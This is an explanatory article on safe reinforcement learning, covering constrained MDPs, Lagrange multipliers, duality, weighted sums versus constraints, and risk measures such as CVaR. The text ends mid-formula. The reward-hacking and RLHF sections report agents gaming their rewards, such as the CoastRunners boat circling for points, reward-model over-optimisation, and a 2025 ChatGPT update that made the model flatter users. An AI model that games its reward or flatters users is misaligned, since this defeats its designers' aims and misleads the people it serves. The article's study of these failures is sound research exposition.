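# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints on return distributions, and reward hacking among several objectives

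## Rewards, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do while pursuing that reward. Much of the early work dealt with games and robots. Since 2019, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models, where both the reward and the harm depend on human judgement.

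A robot that delivers parcels along a city pavement might earn a reward of 10 points when the parcel reaches the door and lose 1 point for every minute on the way, so faster deliveries earn more. A second signal, the cost, records collisions, with 1 point for scraping a kerb and 40 for knocking a person over. Many designers subtract the cost from the reward, but safe reinforcement learning more often keeps the two separate.

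### States, actions and returns

At each step the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and where nearby people are. It takes an action, such as braking or turning left, which leads to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends on the old state and the action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network, and for each state it gives a probability to every available action. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one delivery.

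The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process (MDP), after the assumption that the present state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. Real sensors rarely provide all of this information. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that even in many of their simulated tasks the agent does not observe the full state of the physics simulator, though experience shows that it observes enough to control the machine.

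The return is the total reward collected over an episode. A delivery that takes six minutes has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. Many formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it sets how far ahead the agent plans. Because traffic varies and the policy itself may be random, the same policy produces different returns on different days. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, called the expected return.

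### How a policy improves

Most of the language model training described below uses policy-gradient algorithms, as does much of safe reinforcement learning. The robot first makes a batch of deliveries with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm computes which small change to the network's parameters would make that action more likely in that state. It then multiplies this change by a number for how well things went afterwards, so the action becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy, often many thousands of times.

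The simplest choice for that number is the return from the action onwards. This return is noisy because it also depends on later events, so a good left turn can be penalised for a traffic jam five minutes later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the standard remedy, which is to subtract a baseline that depends only on the state. This reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

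A critic supplies such a baseline. It is a second learned function, usually another network, that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. Suppose the critic predicts 4 points from a street corner, and the robot turns into an alley and collects 6. An action's advantage is how much better it scored than the average for the same situation, so turning into the alley has an advantage of +2, and the update makes that turn more likely. Training shifts each of the critic's predictions towards the reward the robot actually received plus the critic's prediction for the next state. A critic can estimate future cost in the same way.

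A large update can make a policy much worse, because the batch contains only data from the old policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, therefore computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and its objective gives no further gain for moving that ratio more than a set distance from 1.

### A budget for harm

The total cost of an episode is the sum of its costs, and the budget is the number that this total, or some statistic of it, must not exceed. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the budget on the average. In symbols, the problem is

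$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d,$$

where π is the policy, *r* and *c* with the subscript *t* are the reward and the cost at step *t*, the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over episodes, and *d* is the budget. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. The best feasible policy may earn much less than the best policy overall, and the difference is the price of the constraint.

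The formulation comes from engineering. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and proposed optimising one while holding the others within limits. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this formulation, and adds that the usual solution method weights the cost by an adjustable multiplier. With several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost signal and budget, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out.

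Papers differ in how they discount costs, which affects what a budget means. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps, so a budget of 2 permits an average of two scraped kerbs per delivery. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a separate discount factor to costs. If that factor is 0.99, a scrape at step 200 counts for 0.13 of a scrape at the start, so the robot can meet the budget by delaying its accidents.

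The formula also doesn't limit collisions during training, because it constrains only the final policy. Those collisions are harmless in a simulator, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a real machine has no separate training environment and that its exploratory actions usually have consequences.

### What an average leaves out

One policy can produce many total costs and rewards. The cost distribution gives the probability of each total cost, and the return distribution does the same for reward. Here are the cost distributions of two delivery robots.

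| Total cost of a delivery | Probability, steady robot | Probability, erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Mean** | **2** | **2** |

The steady robot scrapes between one and three kerbs on every trip. The erratic one drives perfectly on 95 trips out of 100 and knocks a person over on the other five. With a cost of 1 per kerb and 40 per person, both have a mean cost of 2 per trip (0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2, and 0.05 × 40 = 2), so both are feasible with a budget of 2. The erratic robot is the better solution to the CMDP if it is slightly faster.

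The best statistic to replace the mean is not obvious either. The steady robot exceeds the budget of 2 on a quarter of its trips and the erratic robot on only a twentieth, so a limit on how often a robot may exceed the budget would favour the erratic robot, even though it runs people over. A limit on how bad the worst trips are, such as a limit on the conditional value at risk (the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes), would favour the steady robot.

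The pattern in the invented table also occurs in trained agents. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained two versions of one algorithm to steer a simulated car to a series of goals. The first version, which constrained mean cost, kept the mean slightly below the budget but often exceeded the budget in single episodes, sometimes by more than double. The second version penalised only the part of the cost above the budget. Its average excess was close to zero, and it lost relatively little return. This result comes from one task and was reported by the designers of the second method, so it shows that the problem occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is.

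Stricter constraints also tend to require policies with memory. Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that, by a theorem of Altman's, at least one optimal policy for the CMDP depends only on the current state, so the robot need not remember how many kerbs it has already scraped. This is not true of many constraints on the shape of the distribution, because a robot that must avoid bad totals generally has to know how much of its budget it has spent.

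*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy may meet its cumulative budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes a limit on each action that depends on how much of the budget and the episode remain.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

The reward is often a stand-in for what the designer wants, rather than the faithful measure assumed so far. The reward that the agent optimises is then called the proxy reward, and what it stands for is the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective; *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained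 on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), the boat crashed, caught fire and reversed direction, and still scored about 20% more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The learning algorithm was therefore not at fault, and a better one would only have circled more efficiently.

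### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a reward function for a chatbot that is even as good as the score in a boat race, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. According to Lambert, the canonical recipe is the three-step version that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers train it to imitate well-written answers (about 10,000 in this recipe) until it reliably responds in the form of an answer.

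Next comes the reward model. People see several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine for InstructGPT, on some 33,000 prompts) and rank them. A second network, typically a copy of the language model with a single number as its output, learns to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

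$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. This matters little for maximising the scores but a good deal for setting a budget.

In the third step the language model becomes the policy. The state is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends there, usually without discounting. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The objective contains a second term:

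$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference policy, that is, the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the new model has drifted: it averages, over the answers that the new model writes, the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. With β = 0.1, an answer that is now eight times as likely as before forfeits about 0.2 points of reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

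The penalty is used because the reward model is itself a proxy. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one of the reward models. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for optimisation no longer raised the score from the other. Lambert regards such over-optimisation as unavoidable whenever the reward is learned, and the penalty as a way to delay it.

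Since InstructGPT, developers of leading models have moved to many rounds of training, according to Lambert's 2026 edition. Preference training is still one of the stages, but a growing share of training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Many developers turn off the KL penalty for this kind of reinforcement learning.

### Two open problems

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in the real world. One is constraints that a system should never or rarely violate, and another is rewards that have several objectives or are badly specified. The delivery robot faces both. A limit on the mean total cost doesn't rule out the erratic robot, so the designer has to decide what to require of the distribution of total cost, and then needs an algorithm that can enforce that requirement from a limited number of episodes.

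The other difficulty arises when the designer also wants low energy use and little wear, and adds all the objectives into one score. Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was useful on its own, but the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding the flattery in check. What goes wrong when objectives are added together, and would a constraint on one of them have prevented it?

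## How a constraint differs from a weighted sum

The delivery robot can reach a door by three routes. The slow route uses empty side streets, the fast one crosses a crowded square, and the medium one follows the edge of the square. For simplicity, each route's total reward and total cost are the same on every trip.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 10 |
| Fast | 3 | 20 |

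A designer who wants fewer collisions can choose a weight, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each unit of cost, or set a budget, such as a mean cost of 10 per delivery. Under this budget, the best policy tosses a coin before each delivery and takes the fast route on heads and the slow route on tails. Its mean cost is 10 and its mean reward is 2, whereas the medium route has the same cost and a reward of only 1.8. No weight makes the coin toss the only best policy, although the usual method for solving the budgeted problem uses only weighted sums.

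### Turning a budget into a price

Let *R*(π) be the mean total reward of a policy π, *C*(π) its mean total cost and *d* the budget. The Lagrangian of the CMDP combines them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

*L* subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the budget and adds λ for each unit below it. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ that makes *L* smallest. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can drive *L* towards minus infinity by raising λ without limit. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves *L* = *R*(π). Maximising *L* over policies against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the CMDP.

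Now reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λ*d* is the same for every policy, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

$$\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)=\lambda d+\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big].$$

The problem on the right is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of *r* − λ*c* at each step, and standard methods can solve it, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out. (Reward and cost must share a discount factor here. Otherwise the effective price of a collision drifts over the episode.)

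The slow route scores 1, the medium route 1.8 − 10λ and the fast route 3 − 20λ. With λ = 0.05 the scores are 1, 1.3 and 2, so the robot always takes the fast route. With λ = 0.2 they are 1, −0.2 and −1, so it always takes the slow one. The choice changes at λ = 0.1, where slow and fast both score 1 and medium scores 0.8. The medium route never has the highest score, because it is always 0.2 below the average of the other two.

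To find the multiplier, the algorithm measures the mean cost of the current policy, Ĉ, and moves the price towards balance:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. Take η = 0.003 and start at λ = 0. The robot chooses the fast route and overspends by 10, so the multiplier climbs by 0.03. It passes through 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 and reaches 0.12, where the slow route scores best. Now the robot underspends by 10 and the multiplier falls back to 0.09. From then on it alternates between 0.09 and 0.12, and the robot alternates between fast and slow.

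The update spares the designer from guessing the weight, which is hard to do well. Suppose a fixed weight of 0.15 keeps the robot on the side streets when the fast route's reward is 3. If that reward rises to 5, the robot will cross the square on every trip, since 5 − 20 × 0.15 = 2. A budget of 10 would still limit the mean cost to 10.

### Why the best price is exact

For any λ, let *g*(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This is an upper bound on any feasible policy's reward, because the Lagrangian gives a feasible policy its full reward plus a credit for any unused budget. The duality gap is the lowest value of *g*(λ) minus the highest reward a feasible policy can earn. For the three routes, *g*(λ) is 3 − 10λ when λ is below 0.1 and 1 + 10λ when it is above, so its lowest value is 2, at λ = 0.1. The coin toss earns 2, so the gap is zero.

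Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for CMDPs in general. The result isn't obvious, because the mean reward is not a concave function of the policy, and such problems usually have a gap. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, as well as Slater's condition, which is that some policy stays strictly below the budget, as the slow route does. It covers the full set of random policies, so it doesn't apply to a robot that must pick one route and keep to it. That robot can earn at most 1.8 within the budget, while the bound stays at 2, so the gap is 0.2.

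The proof uses occupation measures. A policy's occupation measure gives, for every state and action, the discounted share of time the policy spends taking that action in that state. Mean reward and mean cost are both linear in these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. So if the best reward is 1 with a budget of 0 and 3 with a budget of 20, it is at least 2 with a budget of 10. More generally, the curve of best reward against budget never falls below the straight line between two of its points. At each point of such a curve, there is a line that touches the curve and never runs below it. The slope of that line is the multiplier that makes the bound exact. If the curve in this example is straight between budgets of 0 and 20, the slope is 0.1, so each extra unit of budget in that range raises the best reward by 0.1.

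Neural networks can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a quantity proportional to the network's error in reproducing action probabilities, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so don't meet the theorem's assumptions. For instance, a robot whose steering angle follows a single bell curve can't split its trips between left and right turns without often driving straight on.

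They also ran a small test in a grid world where the shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap almost vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly, and only to near zero, when they replaced the exact solution with a single policy-gradient step. Coarser policies, which treated groups of neighbouring squares as one, left a larger gap, and the coarsest never learned the task.

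The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy has to allow for the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example, and it is zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

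### The right value and the wrong policy

Two years after the duality theorem, the same four researchers showed that the right multiplier may not determine which policy to use. In the example of the three routes, the slow route, the fast route and every mixture of the two score 1 at λ = 0.1. These policies include the coin toss, but also always crossing the square, which has twice the permitted cost.

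Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove this point with a monitoring task. An agent moves among three places, A, B and C. From A it must go to B or C, and from B or C it can either stay or return to A. It must spend at least a third of its time at B and at least a third at C, and as much time as possible at A. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task.

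Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the first place, λ₁ for each step at the second and λ₂ for each step at the third. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the first place as often as it can, which is half the time, and has too little time left to spend a third at each of the other two. If the larger weight exceeds 1, the agent stays permanently at the place with that weight. If both weights equal 1, all places give the same reward and every policy is optimal, including the correct one. No fixed weighting makes the agent prefer the correct policy to policies that fail.

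Ties like this are common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often has only random optimal policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem also maximizes the weighted sum at the optimal multiplier. When the solutions are random and a deterministic policy achieves the same weighted sum, that sum can't be used to tell them apart.

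The update rule guarantees that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, provided the agent keeps adjusting the multiplier while it works and always follows a best policy for the current value. The guarantee also requires unbiased measurements and a strictly feasible policy. Under these conditions, the agent's mean reward falls short of the optimum by at most η*B*²/2, where *B* bounds how far a measurement can differ from its requirement. For the parcel robot, with η = 0.003 and *B* = 10, the shortfall is at most 0.15. The guarantee no longer holds when training stops. If a developer freezes the policy while the multiplier is at 0.09, the robot always crosses the square, whereas at 0.12 it never does.

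Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state. They train one policy for all values of the multiplier and keep updating the multiplier after deployment, so that it tracks past constraint violations. In a simulated test with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. One could also store every policy from training and draw one at random, but with neural networks this requires storing every set of parameters. A conventional algorithm that adjusts policy and multiplier together would have to keep learning in deployment, and it reacts late. On the monitoring task, the policy switched roughly 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed the threshold, and the shortfall grew in the meantime.

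All of this makes only the averages come out right, so a policy like the erratic robot's can still pass.

### The Pareto front and its hollows

A policy lies on the Pareto front if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on one. All three fixed routes qualify, since each increase in reward comes with more collisions. If the routes are plotted with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical, the mean outcomes of all possible mixtures fill the triangle between the three points, which is their convex hull. Maximising the weighted sum with weight λ selects the last point of the triangle that a line of slope λ touches as it slides upwards. That point is the slow route or the fast route, except when λ is exactly 0.1, where the line touches the whole edge joining them. The medium route lies 0.2 below that edge, so no weight selects it.

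This matters when the designer forbids mixtures or judges each delivery by itself, because the front then has hollows. If mixtures are allowed and only the means count, the robot loses nothing, because the coin toss has a better mean outcome than the medium route. The front of mean outcomes over all random policies is then the upper edge of the hull, which has no hollows. Paternain and colleagues mean this front when they say that weights and constraints trace the same one.

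Suppose that no single delivery may cost more than 15. The coin toss breaks this rule half the time, and the medium route is the best choice, but no weight on cost will select it. A penalty that is not proportional to cost can. If the designer subtracts *w* points for each unit of cost above 15, the scores are 1 for slow, 1.8 for medium and 3 − 5*w* for fast, so the medium route wins when *w* exceeds 0.24. The problem is therefore the linear weights, not the use of a penalty in the reward.

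Such a penalty depends on the total, so the robot again has to track how much of its budget it has used. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with minus infinity once the budget is exceeded. This penalty is highly nonlinear, but the agent is still maximising a single reward.

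Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, explain the difference between the two readings of the budget by the order of two operations. One can average the outcomes and then apply the utility function (the rule that turns several objectives into one score), or apply the function to each outcome and then average the scores. They give the example of a power plant with an emissions limit. If the regulator checks the total for the year, clean days can offset dirty ones, so averaging first is right. If the regulator fines the plant for every day above a set level, the utility function should be applied first. The order makes no difference for a linear utility function, so a weighted sum would give the coin toss the same score as a route that always brought a reward of 2 and a cost of 10. According to Hayes and colleagues, most research on several objectives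 uses linear utilities and averages first.

### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that even a reward that isn't a weighted sum mostly can't replace a constraint, under a strict definition of replacement. They study rewards that are scalar (one number per step) and Markovian (dependent only on the current state and action). They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if mean return puts the policies in the same order. Their first theorem is that if any such reward expresses a ranking based on the mean returns of several objectives, then some weighted sum of those objectives expresses it too. They compare this to Harsanyi's theorem in welfare economics, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from a few conditions on how a group's preferences depend on those of its members.

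So rankings of this kind need nothing beyond a weighted sum, but a constraint can produce a ranking that no weighted sum reproduces. If the robot takes the fast route with probability *p* and the slow one otherwise, then under a mean budget of 10, policies improve as *p* rises to 0.5, and every policy beyond that point ranks below all the feasible ones. A weighted sum gives the mixture a score of 1 + (2 − 20λ)*p*, which is linear in *p* and so can't rise to a peak in the middle and then fall. Skalse and Abate show that no weighted sum can reproduce a constraint on a mean, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that all policies meet or that none can meet. Weighted sums also can't express the goal of maximising whichever objective is doing worst, unless the same objective is lowest under every policy.

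According to Skalse and Abate, a Markovian reward also cannot express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the total reward, or return. Skalse and Abate say that no Markovian reward can reproduce the effect of such a function, because the only changes to the return it can reproduce are rescaling and adding a constant.

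The theorems depend largely on the strict notion of a task. If the designer only wants one particular policy to score highest, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. The robot's designer could award 1 point for the medium route and nothing for the others. But then the fast route, which always breaks the limit of 15, would score the same as the slow route, which never does. Skalse and Abate defend the strict notion because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. That is a good reason in robotics. The theorems also assume a fixed set of states. Adding the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues do, gives the reward information that the original states lacked.

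The theorems also don't establish how much the choice matters in a given application. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained small language models on twelve separate principles, including factuality and low toxicity, and combined the scores in seven ways, such as taking a weighted sum, the lowest score, or the median. All seven beat a single preference model trained on general principles, and the differences among them were indistinguishable from noise. However, Williams compared the seven only on GPT-2-medium, and GPT-4-Turbo judged which answer was better overall, so the test didn't measure how well each method protected the weakest principle.

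### Putting objectives in strict order

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. If safety comes first, the parcel robot always takes the slow route, even if the fast one would earn a thousand points.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recommends this ordering when nobody knows in advance how much safety is attainable. A budget of 10 cannot be met if every route has a cost of at least 12, but a lexicographic agent still takes the safest route. The paper's policy-gradient algorithm optimises the first goal, then optimises the second while using multipliers to keep the first within a small tolerance of the value reached. This tolerance acts much like a budget. If the robot may exceed the lowest attainable mean cost by up to 10, the best policy is again the coin toss.

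They prove convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy, but in the version that learns action values, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which is generally unknown beforehand. They don't claim safety during learning. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, write that the few earlier approaches to such tasks were heuristics without guarantees, and that some failed even to reach the goal state.

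A strict order is also easy to get wrong when written as a single number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose research ideas, using what it calls a lexicographic reward. A judge model checks five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones, such as length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met; otherwise, its reward is the number of primary and secondary criteria met. A perfect proposal therefore gets a reward of 5, while one that fails two primary criteria and meets everything else gets 3 + 4 = 7. The trained model still scored well against larger ones on several criteria, perhaps because its first drafts met only about 1.5 primary criteria on average and so seldom came near the point where the reward drops.

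### The dispute over "reward is enough"

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single scalar reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted the idea of maximising reward but disputed that a scalar reward is sufficient.

Silver and colleagues' first premise is that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and cautious attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues answer that linear weights miss the concave parts of the Pareto front and that no scalar can represent some preferences, such as lexicographic ones. The concave parts disappear when random policies are allowed and only means matter, so the first objection matters mainly when each individual outcome counts. On risk,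 a later proof by Skalse and Abate supports Vamplew and colleagues if the states are fixed. But if the state can include the running total of rewards, a scalar reward given at the end of the episode can be any function of that total, and Silver and colleagues are right about risk.

Silver and colleagues' second premise is that problems with several objectives, or with an attitude to risk, are special cases that a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward will cover. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that methods for lists of rewards are the general ones because a scalar is a list with one entry. They are correct by definition, but Silver and colleagues are claiming that the longer lists can be reduced to one number. That is the first premise again, so the argument about generality can't settle the disagreement by itself.

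Silver and colleagues also claim that several particular abilities could each arise from a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues agree about knowledge and learning, imitation and the basic emergence of language. They disagree about social intelligence and the full complexity of human language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone and keep their trust. Their strongest example is adaptation to new goals. A robot trained on reward minus 0.05 times cost has seen only the scores 1, 1.3 and 2 for its three routes. If its owner later decides that collisions should count four times as much, it can't tell from those scores which route to take. A robot that recorded reward and cost separately can calculate the new scores at once and switch to the side streets.

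The two sides also draw on biology. Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel's reward might be survival time, reproductive success or the absence of pain. Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness, but point out that the animals it produced have many drives. Even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. They conclude that these drives can't be combined into one signal, partly because an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a single reward that depends on the state of the body could weigh pain heavily now and hunger heavily later. The existence of many signals also doesn't show how the brain combines them when it acts.

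Their last argument does not depend on the others. Even if a scalar reward were enough to produce artificial general intelligence, they would still advise against it because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Separate signals keep the harm visible and let people change the budget later without reconstructing it from a sum. But an agent with separate signals still needs a rule for acting on them, and the designer can get that rule wrong too.

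## What a constraint on a cost distribution can require

A designer who keeps reward and cost separate must still choose a risk measure, which turns the cost distribution into the single number that the budget limits. The mean is the most common choice, and the worst possible cost is the most cautious. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider both too extreme for many robots. Knowing that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average would not reassure a passenger, and a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive.

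The measures between these extremes can give very different results for the same robot. Here are three policies for the parcel robot, with a budget of 25 per delivery. *C* is the total cost of one delivery.

| Policy | Total cost of a delivery | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 with probability 0.95, 400 with probability 0.05 | 20 | 7,600 |
| D | 10 or 20 with equal probability | 15 | 25 |

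The worst fraction ε is 0.05 throughout, so the constraints on the tail concern the worst 5% of deliveries.

### The mean and the chance of overspending

All three policies meet the CMDP's constraint, 𝔼[*C*] ≤ 25, and the mean can't separate A from B.

A probability constraint, also called a chance constraint, limits how often the robot may exceed the budget: P(*C* > 25) ≤ 0.05. One can also write it with the value at risk,

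$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\min\{z:\ P(C>z)\le\varepsilon\},$$

which is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds on at most a fraction ε of deliveries. Requiring a VaR of at most 25 is the same as requiring that P(*C* > 25) be at most ε. B costs more than 0 on exactly 5% of deliveries, so its VaR is 0. A and D both have a VaR of 20, which makes B look like the safest of the three.

VaR leaves out the size of the costs beyond the threshold. If B's accidents cost four million instead of 400, its VaR would still be 0. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with ε = 0.3, in which a controller with a 20% chance of costing ten billion has a VaR of 1.99, lower than the VaR of 2 for a controller that never costs more than 3. They consider probability constraints suitable for yes-or-no events, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for harms that vary in size.

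A probability constraint is a mean constraint on a different cost, which is 1 if the delivery's total exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. For a robot that must stay out of certain states, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a substitute that needs no running total: a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state. The probability of at least one such step is never larger than the mean number of them, so a mean of at most 0.05 guarantees a probability of at most 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar guarantee and notes that the two constraints are not equivalent. A robot that enters a forbidden square on 1% of its trips and stays for ten steps each time averages 0.1 unsafe steps per trip, so it fails the mean constraint but meets the probability constraint.

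### The average of the worst deliveries

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall in finance, is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. B's worst 5% of deliveries all cost 400, so its CVaR is 400. A and D each have a CVaR of 20.

CVaR has to be defined carefully when many episodes have the same cost. Suppose B's accidents happened on 3% of deliveries instead of 5%. Its VaR would still be 0, and the costs above 0 would average 400. But the worst 5% of deliveries would include the 3% that cost 400 and another 2% that cost nothing, so the CVaR would be 240. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that averaging the losses beyond VaR can produce a risk measure that isn't coherent when many outcomes have the same loss, as they do here.

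Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids sorting the episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

The formula adds a threshold η to the mean excess over η multiplied by 1/ε, here 20, and minimizes the sum over η. For D, a threshold of 10 gives 10 + 20 × 0.5 × 10 = 110, a threshold of 15 gives 65, and a threshold of 20 gives the minimum, 20. Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(*C* > η)/ε from the second. This lowers the total as long as P(*C* > η) is greater than ε, so the VaR always attains the minimum. The formula is useful in training because, for a fixed η, it contains only an ordinary mean.

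Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead constrain the mean excess over the budget, 𝔼[max(0, *C* − 25)]. This is zero for A and D and 0.05 × 375 = 18.75 for B. Setting η = 25 in the formula shows that CVaR is at most 25 plus 20 times the mean excess, so limiting the mean excess to 0.5 keeps CVaR at or below 35. The mean excess is the same whether the robot exceeds the budget by 0.5 on every trip or by 500 on one trip in a thousand.

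CVaR, for its part, leaves out everything below the tail. It's the same for A and D, although D costs half as much on half of its deliveries. Spectral risk measures use a graded scale. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write them as

$$\rho_{\varphi}(C)=\int_0^1 Q(q)\,\varphi(q)\,dq,$$

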